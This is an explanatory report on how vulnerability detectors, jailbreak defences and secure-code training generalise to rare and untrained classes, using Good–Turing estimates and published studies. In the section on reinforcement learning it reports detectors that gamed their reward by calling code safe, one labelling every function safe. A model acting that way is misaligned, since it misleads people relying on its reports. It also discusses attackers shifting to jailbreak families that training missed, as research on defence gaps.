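Rare classes have few test cases, and a perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence. Suppose a model passes 20 tests on hard-coded passwords without a failure. If its true failure rate were 14%, it would pass each test with probability 0.86 and all 20 with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 0.05. Rates above 14% would make such a clean run rarer still, so the test rules them out at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 14% itself. In general, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n tests without a failure is

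1 − 0.05^(1/n).

To get that limit down to 1%, a researcher needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure.

*VulnScout-C* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a detector on operating-system command injection, but the test included only six vulnerable samples. By the same formula, the detector could miss 39% of such flaws in the long run and still have a 5% chance of catching all six. Its mean F1 of 84.6% is steadier than its score on any one type because the mean covers 25 types and 150 vulnerable samples. Pooling also helps with Mosievskiy's 32 weakest types. Their 278 descriptions are enough to estimate the group's success rate to within about six points, but with an average of nine each, we can learn very little about any single type.

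The number of held-out classes matters as well as the number of test cases. Each round of the system prompt study used about 2,000 test prompts, which is enough to judge the detector against a particular attack family, but there were only four families. If they were a random sample of all such families and the detector coped with all four, then by the formula it could still fail against as many as 53% of the others. More prompts from the same four families would not lower that figure.

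### Estimating the share of cases from new classes

The damage from poor transfer depends partly on how often new classes turn up. It may seem impossible to estimate the frequency of something that has never occurred, but Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way during the Second World War, while they were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

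share of future cases from unseen classes ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of cases so far and f₁ is the number of classes that have occurred exactly once. If 40 classes occur once each in 1,000 cases, about 4% of future cases should come from classes that are not among the 1,000.

Any of the 1,000 cases could have arrived last. A case whose class occurs only once would then have been the first of its class. This is true of 40 cases, so the next case should have roughly a 4% chance of belonging to a new class.

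The estimate can be rough. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a result that its mean squared error is below 1/n for n cases. With 1,000 cases, the typical error is then less than about 3.2 percentage points, which could still be large relative to an estimate of 4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stronger guarantee, which holds whatever the mix of classes. Under that guarantee, at 95% confidence, the true share is within about 16 points of the estimate for 1,000 cases, and within 1.6 points for 100,000.

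It also assumes that the cases are independent random draws from a mix of classes that stays the same. A training set that developers assembled from whatever was available does not meet these conditions, so a company would do better to use a random sample of its own incident records. If a programmer copies one flaw into fifty files, the fifty cases in the records are not independent and amount to one event.

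The result also depends on how researchers draw the boundaries between classes. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the method to classes with fewer than a chosen number of examples, which covers rare classes as well as new ones. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors. One dataset had 14 kinds of activity. When the researchers also distinguished the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, the same recordings fell into 78 kinds of situation, and the share of future cases with too little data rose. A Good–Turing estimate for the CWE could likewise have risen sharply when MITRE stopped merging labels in 2025, even if programmers had made the same mistakes as before.

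### Software testing as a survey of species

The estimate helps testers decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Böhme compares fuzzing to surveying insects in a rainforest, where each input is a captured insect and each route through the program's code is a species. Ecologists already had methods for estimating how many species a survey had missed.

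In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a program that reads images. It tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes occurred exactly once. The estimate is 447 / 63.6 million, or about one new route in 142,000 inputs. After another 12 hours, only 95 routes had occurred exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, which lowered the estimate to about one in 1.3 million. No input had crashed the program, so any route that led to a crash had to be among the unseen ones. The estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

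That limit applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares this to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh. A vulnerability benchmark has a similar restriction. If it contains only open-source projects, the classes that occur once in it can't be used to draw conclusions about flaws found mainly in private industrial software.

Estimating the number of unseen classes is harder than estimating their share of cases. A related formula estimates the number as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so the formula gives about 1,430 unseen routes. By the end of a week, Böhme's estimate of the total had settled at 5,408, which implies that only about 460 routes were unseen at 12 hours, roughly a third of the first estimate.

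The formula can also fail when one case belongs to several classes. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose first run passes through 23 sections of code. The formula divides the 23 sections seen once by the one run and gives a probability of 23, which is impossible. They propose counting the runs that contain at least one section seen only once, instead of counting the sections. In their example, the 100th run enters a long, seldom-used branch, which raises the old estimate from 0.04 to 10.21 but theirs only from 0.02 to 0.03. The same correction would suit vulnerability records with several CWE labels.

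### Why attackers break the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate depends on the next case coming from the same mix as the earlier ones. Some fuzzers violate this because they build new inputs from old ones that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates then fall well below the true risk, because the chance of reaching a particular error grows as the fuzzer learns. A tester who trusts the estimate may stop when the program needs a test orders of magnitude longer.

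People who write jailbreaks adapt deliberately, and they can share a successful new attack family with thousands of others. A family that made up 0.1% of attempts last month could make up half of them next month. Blocking the familiar families also gives attackers a reason to switch to others. An estimate made before the training therefore describes a mix of attacks that the training is likely to change.

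Leaving classes out of training doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model, because the held-out cases stay the same during testing. Fomin raises the same concern about leaving out datasets. The estimate of transfer is more reliable for flaws that programmers create by accident, although attackers still choose which of those flaws to exploit.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company trains a chatbot to resist every family of jailbreak found in a random sample of 1,000 past attempts. Fifty families appear exactly once in the sample, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 5% of future attempts will come from families outside the sample. Before training, 40% of attempts succeed in every family.

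| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of trained families (95% of attempts) | 40% | 10% |
| Success rate of new families (5% of attempts) | 40% | 38% |
| Overall success rate | 40% | 11.4% |
| New families' share of successful attempts | 5% | about 17% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by how often each group occurs, which is how Pal and colleagues divide a model's accuracy into well-covered and poorly covered cases:

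0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 38% = 9.5% + 1.9% = 11.4%.

New families account for 1.9 of the 11.4 points, or about 17%. Their share has more than tripled even though the chatbot became slightly better at resisting them.

The transfer ratio is 2/30, or about 0.07, but the overall rate hardly reflects it. The overall rate would be 11.5% with no transfer and 10% with complete transfer. The company could report a fall of more than two-thirds in successful jailbreaks in any of these cases. A small separate test would not reliably detect the transfer either. To distinguish a success rate of 38% from one of 40% reliably, with separate samples before and after the training, the company would need about 9,300 attempts from new families in each sample.

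The severity of the failures could change the result further. Pal and colleagues account for this by weighting each kind of case. If a successful attempt from a new family did ten times as much harm as one from a known family, perhaps because the company took longer to notice it, new families would cause two-thirds of the harm after the training.

All this assumes that attackers keep attacking in the same way. If they discover which families the training missed and move half their attempts to those families, the overall success rate rises to 24%, and new families account for 79% of the successes. If they move all their attempts, the rate rises to 38%, almost what it was before the company trained the chatbot.

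## Detecting vulnerabilities of rare and untrained types

Researchers usually train vulnerability detectors on one function at a time. A survey that Li and colleagues cite found this set-up in 88% of machine-learning studies on the subject. The detector receives the function's source code and labels it "vulnerable" or "safe", sometimes with a CWE type.

To produce the label, the detector splits the code into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. A neural network adjusts each list based on the surrounding tokens, and its last layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training changes the network slightly to bring the score closer to the function's known label. The network usually comes from a language model pretrained on code, so it already encodes some information about how programs work. Some newer detectors generate a reasoning trace before the label.

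A label marks a function as vulnerable but doesn't identify the faulty line. Any feature that separates vulnerable functions from safe ones will lower the network's training error, even if it is unrelated to the fault. The Juliet test suite, a US government collection of small artificial programs, has functions with "good" or "bad" in their names. *VulnLLM-R* replaced those names with random ones and deleted all comments, because a detector could otherwise have used them to find the vulnerable functions without analysing the code.

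The same researchers found a less obvious shortcut. At first, they used only repaired functions as safe examples. In most datasets, a repaired function differs from the vulnerable one by a few lines, often a single added assertion (a line that stops the program if some condition fails). A detector can do well on such data by looking for the assertion, but this would not help it detect a hard-coded password. They therefore added ordinary functions that had never been vulnerable to the safe examples.

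A network is especially likely to learn shortcuts when the flaw can't be seen in the function itself. *VULPO* gives an example from the Linux kernel, where a driver calls a helper function to get a piece of text and uses the result without checking it. The helper relies on a second helper, which returns nothing if memory runs out. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently classified the driver's function as safe when it received only that function, but found the flaw when it also received the helpers' code. If a training set labels the driver's function "vulnerable" and leaves out the helpers, a network can fit the label only by memorising the function or using some incidental feature of it.

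### Common and rare types in 2023

*The Devil is in the Tails* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to rare types. One of its examples was TreeVul, then the leading system for identifying the type of flaw that a security patch repairs. TreeVul correctly classified 88.5% of patches for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which made up 15.8% of the data, but only 11.1% of patches for incorrect authorisation (CWE-863), which made up 1.3%. This difference was not visible in its overall accuracy of 73.1%.

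The lower figure probably rests on very few cases. The dataset had 6,541 patches, so about 85 of them concerned incorrect authorisation. If a tenth of those went into the test set, TreeVul named one correctly out of nine. Zhou and colleagues also found a gap on a larger scale, however. Across three programming tasks, language models for code did 30% to 254% worse on infrequent labels than on frequent ones. (The upper figure must be relative to the score on infrequent labels, since no accuracy can fall by more than 100%.)

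TreeVul's task was also easier than detection in one respect, because a security patch already implies a flaw. Besides frequency, the two types differ in how much their patches vary. Patches for cross-site scripting tend to look alike, since they make text safe to display on a web page. A patch for incorrect authorisation changes who may do what, which varies from one program to the next. The 2023 result doesn't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of this difference.

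### A new dataset or a new class

Li and colleagues later found that detectors can fail even on types with plenty of training examples. They trained a model called UniXcoder on BigVul, a collection of mostly C and C++ code. Its accuracy was 0.776 on BigVul functions kept back for testing but 0.519 on BenchVul, an independent test that they built. BenchVul has equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, so guessing would score 0.5. Based on the published precision and recall, the model flagged about 91% of the vulnerable functions and 87% of the repaired ones.

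The dataset and the mix of classes both changed between those two tests. Memory errors dominate BigVul, whereas BenchVul covers 25 types equally, in several programming languages. The model did not recover on familiar types, as it should have if unfamiliar ones had caused the fall. Its accuracy did not exceed 0.61 on any of the 25 types, including the memory errors on which it had trained most. When Li and colleagues tested it on C and C++ functions only, its accuracy was 0.552, and it flagged nearly 99% of the vulnerable functions and 88% of the repaired ones. Most of the fall therefore came from the change of dataset, so it is a poor measure of how badly detectors transfer to new classes.

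The type of flaw has a clearer effect on the scores of models trained on better data. Trained on PrimeVul, another C and C++ collection, UniXcoder scored about 0.64 on all of BenchVul and 0.706 on its C and C++ functions. It scored 0.76 on null-pointer errors, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, but only 0.48 on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a web server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Request forgery is rare in the kind of software that PrimeVul covers, but its test cases were probably also written in other programming languages, which may explain part of the gap.

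Li and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets largely to the accuracy of their labels. In earlier checks that they cite, only 25% of BigVul's supposed vulnerability fixes were valid, compared with 86% of PrimeVul's. They built TitanVul by combining seven datasets and filtering the data with language models. UniXcoder scored 0.767 on BenchVul after training on TitanVul, but 0.647 after training on the unfiltered data. Part of this advantage may exist because BenchVul resembles TitanVul. Li and colleagues drew it from the same sources and also filtered it with language models, although they removed functions that appeared in both.

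The TitanVul scores for individual types don't simply rise with the number of examples. The model scored 0.93 on both SQL injection, a common type, and command injection (CWE-77), an infrequent one. It scored only 0.58 on use-after-free (CWE-416), a common error in C code in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. It scored 0.60 on hard-coded credentials, which had 21 samples in the combined data. With 100 test functions per type, a score of 0.60 is barely distinguishable from guessing.

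Command injection closely resembles some of the common types, including SQL injection, but hard-coded credentials do not closely resemble any of them. The two scores are what we would expect if a detector applies what it has learned to similar flaws, but two types are too few to establish that it does.

### Detectors trained on a single type

Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *From Generalist to Specialist*. They trained a separate classifier for each of the five most common vulnerability types in a merged dataset, using vulnerable functions of that type and an equal number of safe functions. They then ran every classifier on a test set with 1,488 vulnerable functions of many types and 29,559 safe ones.

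The classifiers flagged many functions with vulnerability types they had not been trained on. Al Atiiq and colleagues attribute this to characteristics that types share, such as the missing bounds check behind both out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes. Some of these hits could be accidental, so the table compares the share of each type that a classifier flagged with that classifier's false positive rate on safe functions. The shares are calculated from the published counts. Some are upper limits, because Al Atiiq and colleagues list only the ten types that each classifier caught most often.

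| Classifier trained on | Out-of-bounds read | Out-of-bounds write | General memory-bounds error | Improper input validation | Use-after-free | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 91% | 39% | 38% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 63% | 91% | 67% | 46% | at most 18% | 26% |
| General memory-bounds error (CWE-119) | 25% | 35% | 86% | 38% | at most 15% | 16% |
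| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 40% | 33% | 36% | 76% | 14% | 13% |
| Use-after-free (CWE-416) | 18% | at most 10% | 22% | 18% | 84% | 15% |

The classifier for out-of-bounds reads flagged 39% of out-of-bounds writes, well above its false positive rate of 15%. It flagged only 14% of use-after-free errors, about the same as its rate for safe code. Use-after-free is also a memory error, but it arises from the timing of an access, so a bounds check would not prevent it. The other classifiers show much the same pattern, which suggests that transfer depends on how similar two flaws are in the code, and that belonging to the same broad category, such as "memory error", is not enough.

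Labelling could account for some of the transfer. CWE-119 is the parent category of both the read and the write errors, so a function with that label may contain the very flaw the classifier was trained on. "Improper input validation" is also broad enough to cover many memory errors. Labelling is a weaker explanation for the transfer between read and write errors, since those two labels describe different operations.

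Training on every type at once did little to help detect any one type. On a balanced test of out-of-bounds reads, a general classifier caught 136 of 150, and a specialist classifier for that type caught 137. The general classifier raised false alarms on 30% of the safe functions, twice the specialist's rate. On use-after-free, it caught 72 of 92, while the specialist for that type caught 77. If training on the hundreds of other types had helped the general classifier detect these flaws, it should have done better.

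### Training a detector to reason

A detector that reasons about what a program does might depend less on having seen similar-looking code. *VulnLLM-R* tests this idea by training a small language model, with seven billion parameters, to imitate the reasoning traces of two larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

Each larger model analysed each training function eight times. The researchers discarded every trace that reached a wrong verdict and kept the shortest of the correct ones. Work on mathematics and general programming had suggested that this filtering is unnecessary, because a model can learn the form of good reasoning even from wrong answers. The researchers argue that security is different because a small model lacks the necessary knowledge, so it learns false information from wrong traces.

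Filtering removed most of the data. The researchers wrote short rules for functions where every attempt had failed, then let the larger models try again with the rules as hints. One rule, for path traversal (a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder), is to check how the code handles absolute paths. The 73 rules covered 19 weakness types and recovered about 30% more training examples. The researchers then trained the small model on the successful traces without the hints, and finally on shortened versions of those traces.

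To test transfer, the researchers held out 6 of the 24 Python vulnerability types and 14 of the 45 C and C++ types from training. They compared the finished detector with two others, one trained to answer without reasoning and one trained on the raw traces, including the wrong ones. The table gives the F1 scores. The columns for all types include the held-out types.

| Training | Python, all types | Python, held-out types | C, all types | C, held-out types | Java |
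|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered and shortened traces | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Answers only, no reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw traces | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

The detector without reasoning did best on the full sets, but its score fell by 37.6% on the held-out Python types and by 12.9% on the held-out C types. The finished detector's score held steady. That can't be only because the held-out C types were easier, since the detector without reasoning did worse on them. A developer who tested only on the full sets would have chosen the detector that transferred worse.

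The quality of the reasoning traces seems to have mattered at least as much as their presence. The detector trained on raw traces also reasoned, but its score in C fell by 36.9%, more than that of the detector without reasoning. The hints may also have helped directly. A rule such as "check both the lower and the upper limit before using an index" came from one type of vulnerability but applies to several, and the model would have learned it from the traces produced with the hints.

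The test's scoring may exaggerate the advantage of reasoning. The study's main comparison scores detectors on whether they identify the correct CWE type. If the held-out test does the same, a detector trained only to output labels is at a disadvantage, because none of its training examples had a held-out type as the label. It might detect the flaw but label it as a type it saw in training. A reasoning detector can use what its base model learned in pretraining to work towards the correct type. Scoring only whether detectors recognise code as vulnerable would separate the ability to detect a flaw from the ability to name its type.

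The Python test was also too small, at 142 functions, to support a result reported to three decimal places. If the functions were spread evenly across types, about 36 belonged to the six held-out types, which gives a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. That is too wide to show that the detector did equally well on trained and held-out types, although the much larger fall without reasoning is harder to attribute to chance.

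The high score for Java, a language absent from training, should also be interpreted cautiously. All the Java tests came from the Juliet suite, which supplied some of the C training data. Its programs follow templates, so a detector could recognise the structure of a Juliet program in a new language. However, the two comparison detectors could have done the same, and they scored much lower.

The held-out types were new to the detector but not obscure. The researchers excluded weaknesses that were "rarely observed" or had very few examples, and favoured types on MITRE's Top 25. The base model's poor overall performance suggests, as the researchers argue, that their training helped, but it doesn't show how much it helped on the held-out types. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can handle well-documented types that its security training left out, but weak evidence about types that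 hardly anyone has described.

### When the reward favours "safe"

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward for detecting a flaw and naming its type correctly. The detector then called code safe more often. They suspect that naming the right type was so hard that the model earned more reward by not reporting flaws. *VULPO* reports a more extreme case, in which a model rewarded for the correct CWE type learned to call every function safe. This incentive is likely to be strongest for rare types, since a model has the least practice in naming them.

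The remedy in *VULPO* is to reward the explanation and ignore the CWE number. A second language model compares the detector's answer with the public description of the vulnerability and with the patch. Leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward for a correct verdict is

R = 0.4 + 0.2 × l + 0.4 × c,

where l is the score for finding the right lines and c the score for explaining the cause, each 0, 0.5 or 1. A wrong verdict earns −0.4. A detector that finds the right lines but misunderstands the flaw therefore earns 0.6, and one that also explains it earns 1. Training also gives extra weight to vulnerable functions and to cases that the model usually gets wrong.

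Even with the surrounding code, the resulting four-billion-parameter detector correctly judged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function in only 22.6% of attempts. This was about three times the rate of the model it was trained from, and higher than the rates of some far larger general models.

### Finding rare flaws and naming them

Few studies report results on rare types separately. Zhu and colleagues do so for VulInstruct, which uses a language model to detect vulnerabilities without training it further. VulInstruct searches past vulnerabilities for relevant cases, turns them into rules about safe behaviour and gives the model these rules along with the code. They count a detection only if the model also identifies the root cause.

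| System | Common types | Rare types |
|---|---|---|
| VulInstruct (retrieves rules) | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| GPTLens (several prompts, no training) | 25.8% | 24.9% |
| VulTrial (fine-tuned) | 21.4% | 14.4% |

VulInstruct did best on both common and rare types, but its lead over GPTLens was 12.6 percentage points on common types and only 3.9 on rare ones. The retrieved rules therefore helped most where past cases were plentiful, which is evidence against the knowledge transfer that Zhu and colleagues suggest.

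The evidence is weak either way because only about 36 of the 435 vulnerable functions belonged to the rare types. VulInstruct explained about ten of these rare flaws, GPTLens about nine and the fine-tuned system about five. The fine-tuned system had the largest proportional fall, which is consistent with fine-tuning mainly helping with common types, but a difference of two or three functions could also have produced that result.

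Naming a rare flaw is harder than noticing it. In *VULREAD*, Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called R2Vul on a dataset with 267 weakness types. It had an F1 of 0.69 for deciding whether code was vulnerable, but a macro-F1 of 0.028 for naming the type. In one case it correctly flagged a memory leak, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, but gave a fluent explanation that described a different memory error and cited an unrelated CVE.

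Mukhtar and colleagues compared how often each vulnerability type appeared in training with how often the detector's explanations named it correctly. They found low accuracy and poor coverage of the types. Models tended to name a common or related type instead of the correct one, especially when the correct one was rare. A vague but correct warning may still be useful to a developer because it prompts someone to look at the code, while a confident explanation of the wrong flaw could lead to the wrong repair.

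Their own system, VulReaD, uses a database that links every CWE type to at least one of 13 broad groups, such as memory management and access control. A larger model writes one explanation that fits the correct label and one that deliberately doesn't, and the detector is trained to prefer the first. On the same dataset, its macro-F1 for naming the type was 0.30, compared with 0.05 for a version without the database. Its micro-F1, which gives common types more weight, was 0.25, so rare types did no worse than common ones on average, which is unusual.

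Some of that improvement may come from lookups, because the detector also searches the database when it examines new code and sometimes gets several candidate types back. The results for individual types must also be very rough, because the 1,734 test functions are spread over as many as 267 types, which would average fewer than seven per type.

### When the rule is not in the code

Detecting some flaws requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow. Suppose a web shop has a function that takes a document number and returns the document. The function has a missing authorisation flaw if the documents are customers' invoices and nothing else checks who is requesting them, but it is harmless if they are public price lists. A detector given only the code cannot tell these cases apart, however much it has learned about security.

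An out-of-bounds write is different because the rule comes from the programming language. Writing past the end of a block of memory is an error in every C program, so a detector can learn the rule from one project and apply it in another. Rules about who may see an invoice differ between projects, and knowing one project's rules may not help with the next. Zhu and colleagues note that developers seldom write such rules down in code or public documents. They often settle them in design discussions and reviews, so training data that is mostly code rarely includes them.

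Even when a program's rules are written down, they may be far from the function being examined. The program may check who is making a request before it calls the function, or the check may be set in a configuration file. A missing check also leaves no suspicious line to find, so a detector can find the omission only if it first predicts that a check belongs there.

Missing knowledge also causes false alarms. *VulnLLM-R* describes a function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it. The detector reported that an attacker could swap the file between the two steps, which is a real and well-known type of flaw. But the file was probably in a protected system directory where ordinary users can't create or replace anything. The detector identified the pattern correctly, but its report was wrong because it had no information about where the program would run.

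A result from Li and colleagues seems to contradict this account. UniXcoder, trained on DiverseVul, scored 0.71 on BenchVul's examples of incorrect authorisation, the type on which TreeVul had done so badly, and it scored no higher on any other type. BenchVul's design probably explains this. The benchmark includes only flaws that a reader can understand from a single function, which excludes cases where the authorisation rule is outside that function. Where real examples ran short, a language model wrote new ones, with comments describing what the code was meant to do. A comment such as "only the owner may delete this record" would supply the information that real code often lacks.

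If missing information is the main obstacle, telling the detector the relevant security rule should help more than training it on more types of flaw. VulInstruct offers some support for this. From a patch to a messaging library, it derived the rule that programs must check the name on a server's certificate, then found the same omission in an unrelated web filter. When Zhu and colleagues gave the model descriptions of past vulnerabilities without turning them into rules, its F1 fell from 45.0% to 36.5%.

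The certificate rule, though, has been part of a public internet standard since 1999 and applies to almost any program that makes such connections. A detector can't learn who should see a particular shop's invoices from a past vulnerability in another company's product, so someone would have to write that rule down for it. A useful experiment would be to give a detector the written access policy for some programs but not others, and compare how many authorisation flaws it finds in each group.

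### Results in whole projects

Function-level tests leave out the search through a whole program. *VulnLLM-R* presents an agent that examines every function an outside input can reach. For each function, the agent collects code along three routes from the program's entry point and can request more code. The paper tests the agent on five projects with planted flaws from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The projects included the web server Nginx and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP.

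The agents based on language models found more of the planted flaws than conventional tools did. CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, found two, both in the same project. But some of the agents' success came with many false alarms. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the agent flagged 1,834 of FreeRDP's 3,347 functions, and OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. A flaw counted as found if the agent flagged any function that the official repair changed, so an agent that flags more than half of all functions will find many flaws by luck. Both models date from early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

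The specialised detector raised fewer false alarms than either larger model and found a similar share of the flaws. The exception was Nginx, where it missed some use-after-free errors in which the program stores a piece of data in one place and uses it much later in another. The larger models caught these errors even without being shown the relevant code. The researchers suspect that Nginx was in the larger models' pretraining data, an advantage that would disappear with a company's private software.

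Of the 25 flaws planted in the competition, 24 belonged to types that also appeared in the agent's own training projects. Nineteen of the 25 were memory errors: 12 violations of memory bounds, 4 cases of use-after-free and 3 null-pointer errors. The other six were in Java projects and included path traversal and unsafe deserialisation. None involved access control or hard-coded credentials, which were out of scope. Memory errors suit a competition because a crash can confirm them automatically. The organisers would have had to specify who was allowed to do what before they could judge an authorisation flaw.

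The agent also found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects. This shows that it can do useful work outside a benchmark, but not whether any of the flaws belonged to a type outside its training. The serious flaw that VulInstruct found in real software, now registered as CVE-2025-56538, was more similar to known ones. Zhu and colleagues started from the rule behind a known vulnerability and found other code that broke the same rule.

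## Training models to write secure code

Unlike a detector, which examines finished code, a model that writes code must recognise a security risk from an ordinary request, such as one for a function that returns a file by name. Researchers have mainly tried two training methods. Token-level training corrects the model's choices at the points where safe and unsafe programs differ. Reasoning-based training teaches the model to look for possible weaknesses before writing code. Published results suggest that reasoning-based training transfers better to other weaknesses, but the experiments differ in so many ways that the cause is uncertain.

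### SafeCoder's two losses

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested SafeCoder, a token-level method, on small models of the time. Each training example consists of a task, a safe program and an unsafe program that does the same job. In one, the task is to write a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The safe program contains the line `key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)`. The unsafe program is identical except that it has 1024 in place of 2048, which makes the key easier to break. The recommended minimum is 2048 bits.

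Software compares the two programs and sets a marker, m, to 1 for tokens that differ and 0 for all others. Training then minimises the sum of two losses. The loss for the safe program is

L_sec = −Σ m_t log P(s_t),

where s_t is the token at position t and P(s_t) is the probability that the model gives it, based on the task and the earlier tokens. The loss for the unsafe program, with tokens u_t, is

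L_vul = −Σ m_t log(1 − P(u_t)).

Minimising L_sec makes the safe tokens more likely, and minimising L_vul makes the unsafe ones less likely. Suppose each key length is a single token and the model initially gives 2048 a probability of 0.3 and 1024 a probability of 0.6. With natural logarithms, L_sec is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and L_vul is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses fall to about 0.11 and 0.05. The rest of the function has m = 0, so it adds nothing to either loss.

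Concentrating the training on these few tokens made it more effective for the types of weakness it covered. When He and colleagues removed the markers and trained on every token, the share of secure programs was 12 percentage points lower for one model and 11 points lower for another. Removing L_vul lowered the share by 5 and 12 points respectively. But neither loss contains information about why a 1024-bit key is unsafe. A model can fit the RSA example perfectly by learning to write 2048 after `bits=`, which would not help it avoid a hard-coded password.

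To collect examples, He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes on GitHub and kept 465 verified repairs. Adding an older dataset gave them 1,268 examples of 25 weakness types in six programming languages. They repeated examples from the smallest groups and mixed the security data with ordinary instruction data so that the models would keep their other abilities.

### SafeCoder on untrained types

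He and colleagues had each model write 100 programs for each of 60 test scenarios and used the code scanner CodeQL to judge whether the programs were secure. They report an improvement of about 30 points, but this rounded figure also covers comparisons with models that had no instruction training. For the four models that they also tested on types of weakness left out of the training, the table compares two versions that had the same ordinary instruction training, only one of which also had SafeCoder's security training.

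| Model | Secure programs, trained types | Secure programs, untrained types |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% (+29.2) | 61.4% → 57.4% (−4.0) |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% (+24.6) | 49.3% → 50.4% (+1.1) |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% → 90.9% (+21.0) | 63.3% → 62.8% (−0.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% → 89.6% (+26.5) | 57.7% → 67.4% (+9.7) |
| Mean | 65.6% → 91.0% (+25.3) | 57.9% → 59.5% (+1.6) |

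The models gained an average of 1.6 points on untrained types and 25.3 on trained types, a transfer ratio of about 0.06. They started lower on the untrained types, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. Mistral-7B accounts for all of the mean gain on untrained types, and the other three models got worse by 1.1 points on average. With only four models and such varied results, the true mean gain could plausibly be between −8 and +11 points. Even the top of that range is less than half the gain on trained types.

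In *Prompt, Synthesize, Fine-Tune*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) independently tested the published SafeCoder versions of CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B on 93 scenarios covering 44 weakness types, 20 of which were in SafeCoder's training data. On those 20 types, the share of secure programs rose from 43.4% to 67.9% for CodeLlama-7B and from 48.2% to 64.9% for Mistral-7B. On the other 24, with each type given equal weight, it fell from 50.2% to 49.5% for CodeLlama-7B and also fell slightly for Mistral-7B. The baselines are the original models, without ordinary instruction training, so the changes combine the effects of instruction training and security training. The results still agree with He and colleagues' finding that the benefit hardly extends beyond the trained types.

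The average for the 24 untrained types combines large gains and large losses. CodeLlama-7B improved from 37% to 99% on memory leaks but fell from 47.5% to 10.5% on server-side request forgery. The benchmark has only about two scenarios per type, so a change in how a model handles one scenario can greatly change the score for that type. On hard-coded credentials, the share of secure programs rose by 1 point for CodeLlama-7B and 7 points for Mistral-7B.

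One way to improve security on untrained types is to generate training examples for them. In a method called Secure-Instruct, Li, Rabbi and colleagues gave two commercial language models MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses and asked them to write safe programs. They kept the 15,600 programs in which code scanners found no flaw, and these covered all 44 types. After training on them, Mistral-7B wrote secure programs in 93.7% of the tests on hard-coded credentials, up from 66.3%. SafeCoder, which trained the model on other types, raised the rate to 73.3%. That is about a quarter of Secure-Instruct's gain, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

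Secure-Instruct also did better on average than SafeCoder on weakness types missing from SafeCoder's training data, but this isn't transfer, because Secure-Instruct's training data included those types. Secure-Instruct's method can only cover weaknesses that someone has already described.

### Training a model to look for weaknesses

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, April 2026) presents a reasoning-based method. The method starts with 487,000 ordinary programming tasks. A language model selects those for which a plausible solution could contain a weakness from the CWE. This leaves 1,327 tasks, all in Python, that involve 100 weakness types. The most common are path traversal and uncontrolled recursion, in which a program keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory.

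A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, then solves each task with a prompt that tells it to list the weaknesses that could arise, consider whether each applies and plan a defence before writing the program. Finally, the model in training learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and program from the original task alone. It should then look for weaknesses in new tasks without being asked.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to check that it works and withstands an attack. The secure-and-correct rate of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. Three other models gained between 7 and 8.5 points. The training also raised all four models' scores in programming languages other than Python, but it lowered QwQ-32B's score on ordinary programming problems from 59.4% to 52.6%.

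The special prompt also provides the check for existing knowledge described earlier. The prompt alone raised QwQ-32B's rate to 60.7%, a gain of 12.5 points, compared with 14 points from training. Most of the knowledge needed was evidently already in QwQ-32B, but the model seldom applied it unprompted. For the other three models, the prompt alone produced between 17% and 70% of the gain from training. These models may have learned more from the teacher, a stronger model.

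A generic reminder in the prompt to write secure code raised QwQ-32B's rate to 54.1% but lowered another model's from 46.9% to 41.8%.

### From injection flaws to memory errors

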